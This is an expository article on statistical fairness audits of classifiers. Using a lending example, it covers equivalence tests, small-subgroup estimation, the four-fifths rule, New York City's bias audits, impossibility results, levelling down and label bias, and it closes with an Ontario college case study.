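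Herlihy and colleagues' method fits a regression in which race, age and gender each affect the rate, and each combination can have an additional effect. A penalty keeps an effect at zero unless the data support it. For groups of up to 25 patients, estimates from this method and from empirical Bayes were much more accurate than the measured rates. The regression also gave confidence intervals up to 20% narrower than the standard ones, with coverage close to the stated level.

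Pooling is more accurate on average because it accepts some bias in each group's estimate. If one small group really is treated much worse than similar groups, pooling makes its gap look smaller, so an auditor should show the measured rate beside the pooled one.

Collecting more data solves the problem directly, but the number of records needed grows with the number of groups. *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) proves that, with random samples, a reliable test of the largest gap needs records at least in proportion to the number of groups. The paper proposes a weaker criterion that averages over the worst-treated groups instead of taking the single worst. Testing this criterion needs records in proportion to at most the square root of the number of groups, but the average can hide one badly treated group.

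If auditors can choose whom to sample, the number of records needed for this criterion no longer depends on the number of groups, but it grows as 1/ε⁴, where ε is the gap to detect. For a gap of 0.05, that is 160,000 records, ignoring constant factors. Testing the largest gap takes on the order of k/ε² records, where k is the number of groups. That is 6,400 for 16 groups, so this criterion needs fewer records only above about 400 groups. The lender's simpler option is to collect outcomes for more people in its smallest subgroups, where that is lawful.

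The lender can also report the interval for a small group even when it is too wide to show whether there is a violation. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) point out in *KAISEN* that an audit can find no significant disparity either because none exists or because the group was too small to reveal one. They audited simulated patient data across 15 characteristics, such as income and insurance. The rank correlation between a characteristic's gap and its number of significant findings rose from 0.56 to 0.78 when they divided the gap by the smallest one the data could detect. Whether a result is significant therefore depends partly on group size, so an auditor who publishes only significant results can leave out disparities in small groups.

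For the subgroup with 32 approvals out of 46, the lender would report the counts and the 95% Wilson interval for the TPR, 0.55 to 0.81. The upper end equals the overall rate, and the lower end is 26 percentage points below it.

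## Can held-out data show that a classifier complies?

In the lender's test on 5,000 applicants, the TPR was 0.024 higher in group A than in group B. The 95% interval, −0.020 to 0.069, includes gaps above the lender's tolerance of 0.05, so a rule that violates the constraint could well have produced the same data. The lender could still easily present the result as a pass, because the estimated gap is less than half the tolerance and the interval includes zero.

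### Three questions about one gap

An analyst can ask three questions about a measured gap. Each starts from an assumption, the null hypothesis, which the analyst rejects only if the data contradict it.

| Question | Assumption at the start | Evidence against it | Lender's interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there any gap? | The gap is zero | 95% interval excludes zero | −0.020 to 0.069 |
| Is the gap larger than the tolerance? | The gap is at most 0.05 | 90% interval lies wholly outside ±0.05 | −0.013 to 0.062 |
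| Is the gap smaller than the tolerance? | The gap is at least 0.05 | 90% interval lies wholly inside ±0.05 | −0.013 to 0.062 |

The lender's data are consistent with each of these assumptions. They don't show whether a gap exists or, if one does, whether it is small enough.

Tang and colleagues' formal test checks whether the gap is too large by comparing a lower confidence bound with the tolerance. A bound between zero and the tolerance is evidence of a gap but not of a violation. It doesn't show compliance either, because a lower bound doesn't limit how large the gap could be.

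### Why "no significant gap" is not a pass

Some audits nevertheless treat the failure to detect a violation as compliance. In their earlier work on empirical likelihood, Tang and colleagues test whether every gap is exactly zero and "issue a certificate of fairness" if the interval contains zero. Their version with a tolerance also presumes that a group is treated acceptably unless there is evidence against it.

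A small test set gives a wide interval, which usually includes zero. Suppose a rule approves 81.8% of repayers in group A and 71.8% in group B, a true gap of 10 percentage points, twice the tolerance. With 1,000 test applicants, only about 74 are repayers from group B, and the standard error of the gap is 5.5 points. The 95% interval then includes zero in 56% of samples, and the rule gets a certificate each time. With 200 applicants, it would get one in more than 80% of samples.

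Groups below the resolution limit that Ferrara and colleagues calculate would pass even if the lender refused everyone in them.

With a lot of data, the same test rejects rules that comply. If the true gap is 0.02, well within the tolerance, and the lender tests 100,000 applicants, the interval excludes zero in 98% of samples. So with this test, too, lenders have a reason to collect little data.

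### The equivalence test

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the lender. The statistician Donald Schuirmann introduced the standard version in 1987 for drug regulation, where a company has to show that two medicines are nearly equivalent and not merely that a trial found no difference. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, apply it to fairness audits. For the lender it has three steps:

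1. Fix the tolerance, here 0.05, and the accepted chance of wrongly declaring compliance, here 5%.
2. Check that the measured gap plus 1.645 standard errors is below 0.05. If so, the data rule out a gap of 0.05 or more in favour of group A.
3. Check that the measured gap minus 1.645 standard errors is above −0.05, which rules out an equally large gap in favour of group B.

The lender may declare compliance only if both checks succeed, which is the same as requiring the 90% interval for the signed gap to lie wholly inside the tolerance. A 90% interval is enough for a 5% error rate because the true gap cannot be too large in both directions at once. If group A's true advantage is 0.05, the lender can wrongly declare compliance only when the whole interval falls below 0.05, which happens in at most 5% of samples.

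The lender's upper confidence limit is 0.024 + 1.645 × 0.023 = 0.062, which is above 0.05, so the data do not show compliance. Newcombe's method gives 0.064, which leads to the same conclusion. If the true gap were exactly 0.05, about 13% of samples would produce a measured gap of 0.024 or smaller, which is too often to rule out a true gap of that size.

Huang and Hooker allow three verdicts. A rule passes if the interval is inside the tolerance and fails if the interval is entirely outside it. Otherwise the verdict is "Insufficient Information", as it is for the lender's rule. This does not count as a pass and should lead to collecting more data or following a procedure agreed beforehand.

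The table compares the equivalence test with the practice of passing any rule whose 95% interval includes zero. It gives the approximate chance of a pass:

| Test applicants | Gap of 0.02: no significant gap | Gap of 0.02: equivalence | Gap of 0.10: no significant gap | Gap of 0.10: equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 93% | 0% | 56% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 86% | 31% | 2% | 0% |
| 100,000 | 2% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

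With more data, the equivalence test is more likely to pass a compliant rule, so a lender with a compliant rule has a reason to collect more.

Equalized odds requires both the TPR gap and the FPR gap to pass. Each test can use its own 90% interval without a multiple-testing correction, because a rule that violates the constraint in one rate can pass overall only if the test for that rate wrongly passes it. The lender's FPR gap has a 90% interval of −0.079 to −0.005, so it does not pass either.

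For a ratio, the tolerance becomes a range such as 0.8 to 1.25. The 90% interval for the lender's ratio of approval rates is 0.841 to 0.935, so the data show compliance on this measure. With the same rates but only 1,000 applicants, the lower limit would be 0.787, which is below 0.8, so the data would not show compliance.

Huang and Hooker tried their protocol on the prices that 34 car insurers quoted for one standard driver across Illinois. After allowing for risk and location, quotes were $34 to $158 a year higher in mostly non-white areas, and every insurer failed the test. The data describe postal areas instead of individual customers, and the industry disputes the measure of risk, so the results are more useful as an illustration of the method than as evidence about the companies.

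Huang and Hooker also checked whether the insurers used other variables as stand-ins for race. With the usual standard error, which treats two regressions on the same prices as independent, the audit flagged no insurer. With the corrected standard error, the effect was statistically significant for all 34 insurers, but it exceeded the minimum size they had set for only 16. An audit with a sound decision rule can therefore reach the wrong verdict if its standard errors are wrong.

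### How many people the test needs

Suppose the lender's true gap is zero and it wants an 80% chance of passing. With a standard error of s, it passes when the measured gap is within 0.05 − 1.645s of zero. The gap may land too far out on either side, so each side can take up 10% of samples. In a normal distribution, 10% of values lie more than 1.282 standard errors above the mean. This gives

0.05 − 1.645 · s = 1.282 · s, so s = 0.05 / 2.927 = 0.0171

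Both groups have a TPR of 0.818, and each repayer contributes a variance of 0.818 × 0.182 = 0.149. Group A has 5.95 times as many repayers as group B. If n is the number of repayers in group B, then

s² = 0.149/n + 0.149/(5.95 · n) = 0.174/n

n = 0.174 / 0.0171² ≈ 600

Group B's repayers are 7.4% of all applicants, so the lender needs about 8,000 test cases. With the 5,000 it has, even a perfectly fair rule would pass only about half the time. Below roughly 2,500, no rule could pass, because the confidence interval would be wider than the tolerance range even if the measured gap were zero.

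Huang and Hooker's planning formula uses 0.842 where the formula here uses 1.282, because theirs considers only one of the two limits. That works when the true gap is clearly nearer one limit. When the true gap is zero, their formula gives about 430 repayers in group B, and with that number the lender would pass only 60% of the time.

The numbers rise steeply if the true gap is not zero:

| True gap | Repayers needed in group B | Test applicants |
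|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 8,000 |
| 0.02 | 1,300 | 17,000 |
| 0.04 | 12,000 | 165,000 |

This is another reason to fit the thresholds to a gap well below the tolerance. A lender that uses the whole tolerance to gain accuracy can almost never show that it complies.

The lender can reduce the sample it needs by averaging approval probabilities instead of counting the results of coin tosses. If the true gap is zero, this lowers the requirement to about 400 repayers in group B and 5,400 applicants. The lender could instead test about 1,000 repayers from each group, which takes about 4,600 applicants. Sampling more heavily from group B does not distort the TPRs, because the lender calculates each group's TPR separately.

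Whether the lender should bear this burden depends on which mistake is worse. Huang and Hooker think the lender should bear it in a regulatory audit, and Cherian and Candès regard a false certificate as more harmful than a false alarm. But a small lender with a fair rule may never have 8,000 known outcomes, and treating insufficient information as a failure would penalise it for its size. The separate verdict avoids this. Such a lender can still publish its interval and state the smallest tolerance its data would support (0.062 in the example), as long as it does not present that figure as the tolerance it had chosen.

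### The four-fifths rule

US employment guidelines have combined these questions since 1978. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal agencies generally regard a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact, but not a ratio above it. The comparison uses the measured rates and makes no allowance for chance.

Statistical significance matters for the exceptions. A smaller difference can still be adverse impact if it is "significant in both statistical and practical terms", and a larger one may not be if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant.

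Suppose the lender's approval rates came from a hiring test. The ratio of 0.887 is above four-fifths, but the 95% interval for the difference, 0.034 to 0.102, excludes zero. An agency could still find adverse impact if it thought a difference of 6.8 percentage points mattered in practice. Suppose instead that a small firm hires 10 of 20 men and 3 of 10 women. The ratio of 0.6 is below four-fifths, but the interval for the difference runs from about −0.16 to 0.56, so the exception for small numbers may protect the firm.

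A shortage of data therefore helps the employer here, whereas in an equivalence test it would count against a claim of compliance. Favoring the employer makes sense for a rule that tells agencies when they have grounds to accuse someone, but it makes much less sense to quote a ratio above 0.8 as proof of fairness.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission voted 2–1 on 8 December 2026 to drop these selection standards, including the four-fifths rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026) also reports that the commission has approved a final rule. Employers lose a numerical guide but can still be liable under Title VII for tests with unequal effects. The Labor Department has its own copy of the guidelines, which eCFR's *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection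 Procedures* (1978) still included in June 2026.

### New York City's bias audits

Local Law 144 of 2021 regulates automated hiring tools in New York City, and the city's Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) calls it the first law of its kind in the country. Under the city's rule, an independent auditor calculates an impact ratio for each category of sex, race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Black women. The ratio is the category's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected category. For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the "scoring rate" instead of the selection rate. The calculations described in Inside Privacy's *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023* include no confidence interval, significance test or pass mark.

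Under the rule, the auditor may leave out any category with less than 2% of the data, but CIO Dive reports that the published summary must then justify the omission and give the category's number of applicants and its rate. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) also requires the summary to state how many people of unknown category the tool assessed.

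A category's share of the data is a poor measure of how precisely its rate is estimated. In an audit of a million applicants, an auditor could leave out a category of 19,000, even though its rate would be very precise. In an audit of 300, a category of six would have to stay in, and one more or one fewer hire would change its rate by 17 percentage points. Since the rule already requires the counts for small categories, publishing an interval for every ratio would take little extra work.

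The department has more money and staff and has become more aggressive in its enforcement generally, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). Employers therefore face more risk, but a published audit with a ratio close to 1 would not show how much of the result is due to chance.

Insurance regulators have come closer to stating a tolerance. Colorado and New York State require insurers to show that their pricing does not discriminate, and Huang and Hooker use Colorado's threshold of a 5% price gap as the limit for an equivalence test.

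### Repeated audits and the report

If a lender audits every quarter and its true gap is exactly at the tolerance, each audit on new people has a 5% chance of a wrong pass, and ten audits have a 40% chance of at least one. Sequential methods keep the overall chance at 5%, either by dividing that 5% among the planned audits or by using wider intervals that remain valid however many audits the lender runs.

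Huang and Hooker recommend fixing every choice before anyone examines the data, including the criterion, the tolerance, the standard error formula and the sample. They also advise recording the model version with each result and setting a trigger for the next audit. With those choices fixed, the lender can report its test in six sentences:

The lender uses a separate threshold for each group, and a random draw for group B applicants who score 0.4, to equalise the true positive rate. Before testing, it set a tolerance of 5 percentage points for the gap between the groups' rates. It chose the thresholds on one sample and tested the finished rule once on 5,000 other applicants with known outcomes. Of the 4,000 in group A, 2,200 repaid, and of the 1,000 in group B, 370 repaid. The rule approved 1,790 of group A's repayers (81.4%) and 292 of group B's (78.9%), a gap of 2.4 points (95% confidence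 interval −2.0 to 6.9). The 90% interval, from −1.3 to 6.2, extends beyond the tolerance, so the test shows neither compliance nor a violation. The rule decided 73.2% of cases correctly (95% interval 72.0% to 74.5%). The lender did not test smaller subgroups, later applicants or the effect of refitting the thresholds.

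## What can a classifier that meets the constraint still get wrong?

Suppose the lender collects more outcomes and the 90% interval for its TPR gap falls inside the tolerance. Its rule then complies with equal opportunity, but people could still object to it because it fails other reasonable standards of fairness and treats equally risky applicants differently. Other rules can comply without helping anyone, and the repayment records used to calculate every rate may be wrong.

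### Calibration conflicts with equal error rates

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) prove in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that a score can meet three fairness conditions at once only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same base rate. The score must be calibrated in each group, people with a positive outcome must have the same average score in every group, and people with a negative outcome must too. The last two conditions are the counterparts of equal TPRs and equal FPRs for scores instead of decisions.

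The lender's scores are calibrated, so they fail the other two conditions. Repayers have an average score of 0.70 in group A and 0.55 in group B, and defaulters average 0.37 and 0.26. A little algebra shows why. Let p be a group's base rate, x the average score of its repayers and y the average score of its defaulters. In a calibrated group the average score equals the base rate, so p = p·x + (1 − p)·y, which rearranges to

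p / (1 − p) = y / (1 − x)

If x and y are the same in both groups, the right-hand side is the same, so the base rates must be too, unless x = 1 and y = 0, which is perfect prediction. Allowing a tolerance doesn't remove the conflict, because Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the data allow nearly perfect prediction.

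Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the equivalent result for yes-or-no decisions. With PPV for the positive predictive value, every classifier satisfies

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

With a threshold of 0.6, group A has a PPV of 0.75, a TPR of 0.818 and an FPR of 0.333. If group B had the same PPV and TPR, its lower base rate would give it an FPR of 0.160, so the groups cannot match on all three rates. Under the lender's exact equalized odds rule, the PPVs differ, with 73% of group A's borrowers repaying compared with 56% of group B's.

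Chouldechova used the formula to explain a dispute about COMPAS. Journalists at ProPublica had found that the tool wrongly labelled Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind it, replied that the people it labelled high risk reoffended at similar rates in both groups. Both were right, because the recorded reoffending rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so a tool with equal predictive values had to have unequal error rates.

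Under equalized odds, the gap in approval rates equals the base-rate gap multiplied by TPR − FPR, as McNamara (2019) proves in *Equalized Odds Implies Partially Equalized Outcomes Under Realistic Assumptions*. For the lender, that is 0.18 × (0.850 − 0.392), or 0.083. Any imperfect classifier that does better than chance and satisfies equalized odds has an approval gap greater than zero but smaller than the base-rate gap.

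These results are a reason not to claim that a rule is fair in every sense, but they don't show that group thresholds are a mistake. Kleinberg and colleagues don't recommend any particular condition. The lender's thresholds also leave its scores calibrated, so a loan officer can still read 0.4 as a 40% chance of repayment in either group. The lender has to say which rate it equalised and publish the others.

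### Levelling down

A lender can also close a gap by treating the better-off group worse. So far its best rules have raised group B's TPR, mainly because group A is four times as large. If the groups were equally large, the most accurate equalized odds rule would leave group B exactly where it was:

| Rule, groups of equal size | TPR, A | TPR, B | FPR, A | FPR, B | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
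| Single threshold of 0.6 | 0.818 | 0.568 | 0.333 | 0.143 | 75.0% |
| Most accurate equalized odds rule | 0.568 | 0.568 | 0.143 | 0.143 | 72.4% |
| Equalized odds without lowering any TPR | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.364 | 0.364 | 72.0% |

Under the most accurate rule, 138 people per 1,000 in group A who would have repaid lose their loans, and nobody in group B gains one. The best equal opportunity rule refuses the same 138 people, but is only 0.02 percentage points more accurate than raising group B's TPR would be.

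A classifier can meet the constraint by making one group worse off, which Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) call levelling down in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*. This happens because the constraint requires equal rates but doesn't set their level, so the level is whichever gives the highest accuracy. Changing uncertain decisions in both groups loses the least accuracy, so the optimum usually makes one group worse off and the other better off. In their cancer screening example, a hospital has already lowered the threshold for Black patients as far as it thinks acceptable, and a gap remains. The hospital can close the gap only by missing more cancers in white patients, which helps no Black patient.

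In introductory examples from both Fairlearn and AIF360, part of the improvement came from lowering the better-off group's rate. Those examples changed the training or the data, but thresholds can have the same effect. On the credit scores that Hardt and colleagues studied, equalized odds made loans slightly harder to get for people in every racial group who would repay them.

Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, measured a much larger loss on four census prediction tasks. Equalized odds thresholds lowered accuracy by 13.3 percentage points, both overall and for the worst-off combination of race and sex. Some of that loss arose because the thresholds changed how many people get a positive prediction. Balanced accuracy, which is less sensitive to this change, fell by 5.7 points overall and 3.2 points for the worst-off combination. Cruz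 and Hardt's rules lost far less on similar data, probably because they allowed a tolerance and compared fewer groups. When Tomar's thresholds narrowed a gap by race or sex, they kept accuracy within one point of the uncorrected model in only 1.7% of cases, so an auditor with that limit on lost accuracy would rarely have chosen them.

Levelling down can also satisfy a legal settlement. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) examined a system that Meta built to reduce differences in who sees ads for opportunities. The system improved the measures written into the settlement, but it also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw the ads, which the settlement did not prevent.

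Mittelstadt and colleagues propose a minimum rate for every group instead of equal rates. A minimum TPR of 0.818 would give the lender its existing equal opportunity rule. A minimum of 0.70 would require approving only 41% of the people in group B who score 0.4, but would leave a gap of 0.118, more than twice the tolerance. A lender that wants both equality and protection from levelling down can require equal rates and also forbid any group's rate to fall below its own baseline, as *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes. If the baselines are the original TPRs, both groups get a TPR of 0.818.

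Another approach is to reward improvements for the worst-off group only. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) shows that giving more weight to this goal never lowers any group's approval rate, while giving more weight to equality can lower the better-off group's. However, the minimum has to apply to each group's own rate. A rule that instead compares what share of each group reaches some minimum can still lower that share in all groups, according to *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024).

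These remedies assume that the lender can make more loans. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) distinguishes the levelling down that a fixed budget makes unavoidable from any further levelling down caused by the fairness method. At its real group sizes, the lender makes 540 loans per 1,000 applicants. If it could make no more, equal opportunity would give both groups a TPR of 0.768. Group A's TPR would fall by 0.050 and group B's would rise by 0.200, so in this case group A's loss does make group B's gain possible.

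The violation is zero whether both groups' TPRs are 0.568 or 0.818, so it cannot be used on its own to tell these outcomes apart. The lender should publish each group's rates before and after the correction.

### Should everyone face the same threshold?

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, object to equalising error rates at all. They argue that a group's error rates depend on how its members are spread across levels of risk, so a gap can appear even when the decision maker treats equally risky people alike. The lender's original gap arose this way.

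They propose instead to estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible, choose an acceptable level of risk, and apply it to everyone. The estimate could use group membership where that improves accuracy. For example, women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal histories, so a gender-neutral score overstates women's risk. Wisconsin uses separate tools for women and men.

The equal opportunity rule approves 77% of group B's applicants with a score of 0.4 and none of group A's, though they are equally likely to repay. Benítez-Peña and colleagues treat this as a general conflict between group fairness and individual fairness. The rule may also hurt the group it is meant to help. Of the 232 extra loans per 1,000 people in group B, 139 end in default, which can damage the borrower's credit record. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017), Corbett-Davies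 and others make a similar argument about detaining defendants before trial, where equalising the usual rates means releasing more high-risk defendants. They suggest that a court could instead raise the detention threshold for everyone, so that fewer people would be wrongly detained in every group.

Hardt and colleagues answer that someone has to bear the burden of uncertain predictions. Under a single threshold, it falls on group B's repayers when the lender cannot tell them apart from defaulters, and they can do nothing about it. Equal opportunity shifts the burden to the lender, which can pay for better predictions.

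Equal opportunity gives the lender more incentive to learn about group B, the smaller group. Suppose the lender adds the feature that splits group B's 0.4 scorers into people at 0.2 and people at 0.6. Under a single threshold, this would raise overall accuracy from 75.0% to 75.6%. Under equal opportunity, it would raise accuracy from 74.1% to 75.5%, more than twice the gain, because the lender would no longer need to approve so many people who default.

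The two sides partly agree. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that a calibrated score can discriminate. For example, a bank could base its scores only on neighbourhood, ignoring income and credit history, and refuse creditworthy people in poor areas even though the scores were calibrated. They also accept that different lending standards might improve the distribution of wealth in the long run, though they doubt that equal error rates are the way to achieve this. Hardt and colleagues advise investing in better features and data first, and adjusting thresholds only when that is no longer possible.

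The case for a single threshold is therefore strongest when the score already uses everything the lender could reasonably find out about applicants and a default seriously harms the borrower. It is much weaker when the lender has never tried to predict defaults accurately for the smaller group.

### When the recorded outcome is wrong

Equal opportunity equalises the TPR among people whose records show a positive outcome, but those records can be wrong. Corbett-Davies and Goel call such errors label bias. In their main example, police are more likely to arrest Black people than white people who commit the same minor offence, so a model that predicts arrest overstates how often Black people reoffend. Corbett-Davies and Goel suggest predicting outcomes less prone to this problem, such as arrests for violent crime.

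Suppose that 60 of every 1,000 people in group B scored 0.1 and repaid, but a billing error recorded them as defaulters. The group then has 430 repayers, not the 370 in the records. The lender's equal opportunity rule still approves 302.7 of them, so the true TPR is 0.704 rather than the recorded 0.818. Every test on those records would show equal TPRs, and more data with the same error would only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

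Even with correct records, the same statistics can have different causes. Hardt and colleagues construct two imaginary populations to prove this. In both there are two equally large groups, and 88% of one and 12% of the other have a positive outcome. In terms of lending, the two cases are:

- An applicant's financial activity depends only on whether they will repay. Group membership also helps predict repayment, so the most accurate score adds a point to the activity measure for one group and subtracts a point for the other.
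- Repayment depends only on income, which differs between the groups. The most accurate score is income alone and does not use the group.

The outcome, the group and the most accurate score have the same joint distribution in both cases, so any test that uses only these three quantities gives the same result for both, even though the first score involves profiling by group and the second does not. The correction for equalized odds is also the same, but it removes the group adjustment in the first case, while in the second it adjusts income by group, which Hardt and colleagues compare to affirmative action. Even with the features in the data, telling the cases apart requires knowing what the features measure and what causes them.

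Hardt and colleagues don't treat meeting the constraint as proof that a rule is fair. They also treat a violation as a reason to investigate, not as proof of unfairness.

### A warning system in Ontario

Many of these problems appeared together when McConvey and colleagues tested fairness corrections on student records from a public college in Ontario. Colleges buy systems that predict which students will not finish their programmes, and advisers contact the students these systems flag. Here the favourable decision is a prediction of success, so a false positive is a struggling student whom no adviser contacts. A false negative is a successful student who takes up an adviser's time and may feel stigmatised.

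They had 168,550 records of first-semester students. They trained a model on half, calibrated it and set up the corrections on a quarter, and tested everything on the remaining 42,138. They applied six corrections, which treated the model as a sealed product, to age, gender and residency separately. The table gives three of them for residency:

| Method | Predicted to succeed: domestic | Predicted to succeed: international | TPR: domestic | TPR: international | FPR: domestic | FPR: international |
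|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated model, no correction | 0.756 | 0.916 | 0.921 | 0.981 | 0.438 | 0.563 |
| Reject option | 0.713 | 0.921 | 0.883 | 0.983 | 0.384 | 0.582 |
| Bias mitigation | 0.756 | 0.956 | 0.921 | 0.990 | 0.438 | 0.773 |
| Equal approval rates | 0.470 | 0.436 | 0.629 | 0.500 | 0.164 | 0.087 |

Reject option and bias mitigation both widened the gap in favourable predictions, from 16 percentage points to 21 and 20 respectively, because McConvey and colleagues had programmed both to treat the smallest group as disadvantaged. International students were the smaller group, but the model already gave them more favourable predictions. Bias mitigation changed 706 predictions, all for international students, and raised the share of struggling international students who were missed from 56% to 77%.

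They then reran both methods, defining the disadvantaged group as the one with the lowest rate of favourable predictions. Reject option narrowed the gap to about 9 points, though it missed more struggling domestic students. Bias mitigation changed no predictions. The new definition is also a guess about who is disadvantaged, because the study cannot establish whether international students' higher rates come from a biased model, selective admissions or better support.

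The last method in the table is the quantile rule for demographic parity, with the common rate set at 50%. It brought the rates close together but cut TPRs sharply. McConvey and colleagues put the falls at 0.30 to 0.37, but their figures show a fall of 0.48 for international students. The method also missed far fewer struggling students, but only by flagging about half of all students, compared with 8% to 25% under the uncorrected model. With 15 advisers and 3,000 new students, each adviser would have about 100 students to contact in the first weeks of term. Much of the harm comes from choosing 50%, since demographic parity allows any common rate and one near 80% would have stayed much closer to the original predictions.

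Another correction met an equal opportunity tolerance of 0.05 for gender by predicting success for nearly everyone, which raised the TPR to 0.998 for women and 0.995 for men. But the share of struggling students whom the system missed rose from 56% to 84% among women and from 41% to 73% among men. Equal opportunity does not limit this error. McConvey and colleagues call corrections "fairness theatre" when they improve the reported measure while the errors that students face stay the same or get worse.

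The 42 test students whose gender was recorded as unknown did badly under most methods. In the calibrated model their TPR was 0.667 (12 of 18 successful students), with a 95% interval from 0.43 to 0.88, compared with 0.966 for women and 0.931 for men. The interval lies below both figures, so the disadvantage is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. Small groups can also distort the reported violation. On one census task, Narla found that thresholds raised the demographic parity gap from 0.302 to 0.373 across all groups, but reduced it to 0.078 among groups with at least 30 test records.

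The Ontario results come from one college, and the researchers tested the corrections on a replica of its system because they could not run them on the vendor's model. They also wrote their own versions of the six methods and adapted some of them substantially. The results are less certain still because the college counts students who transfer elsewhere as unsuccessful. McConvey and colleagues expect the kinds of failure they found to recur in other purchased systems, but not at the same rates.
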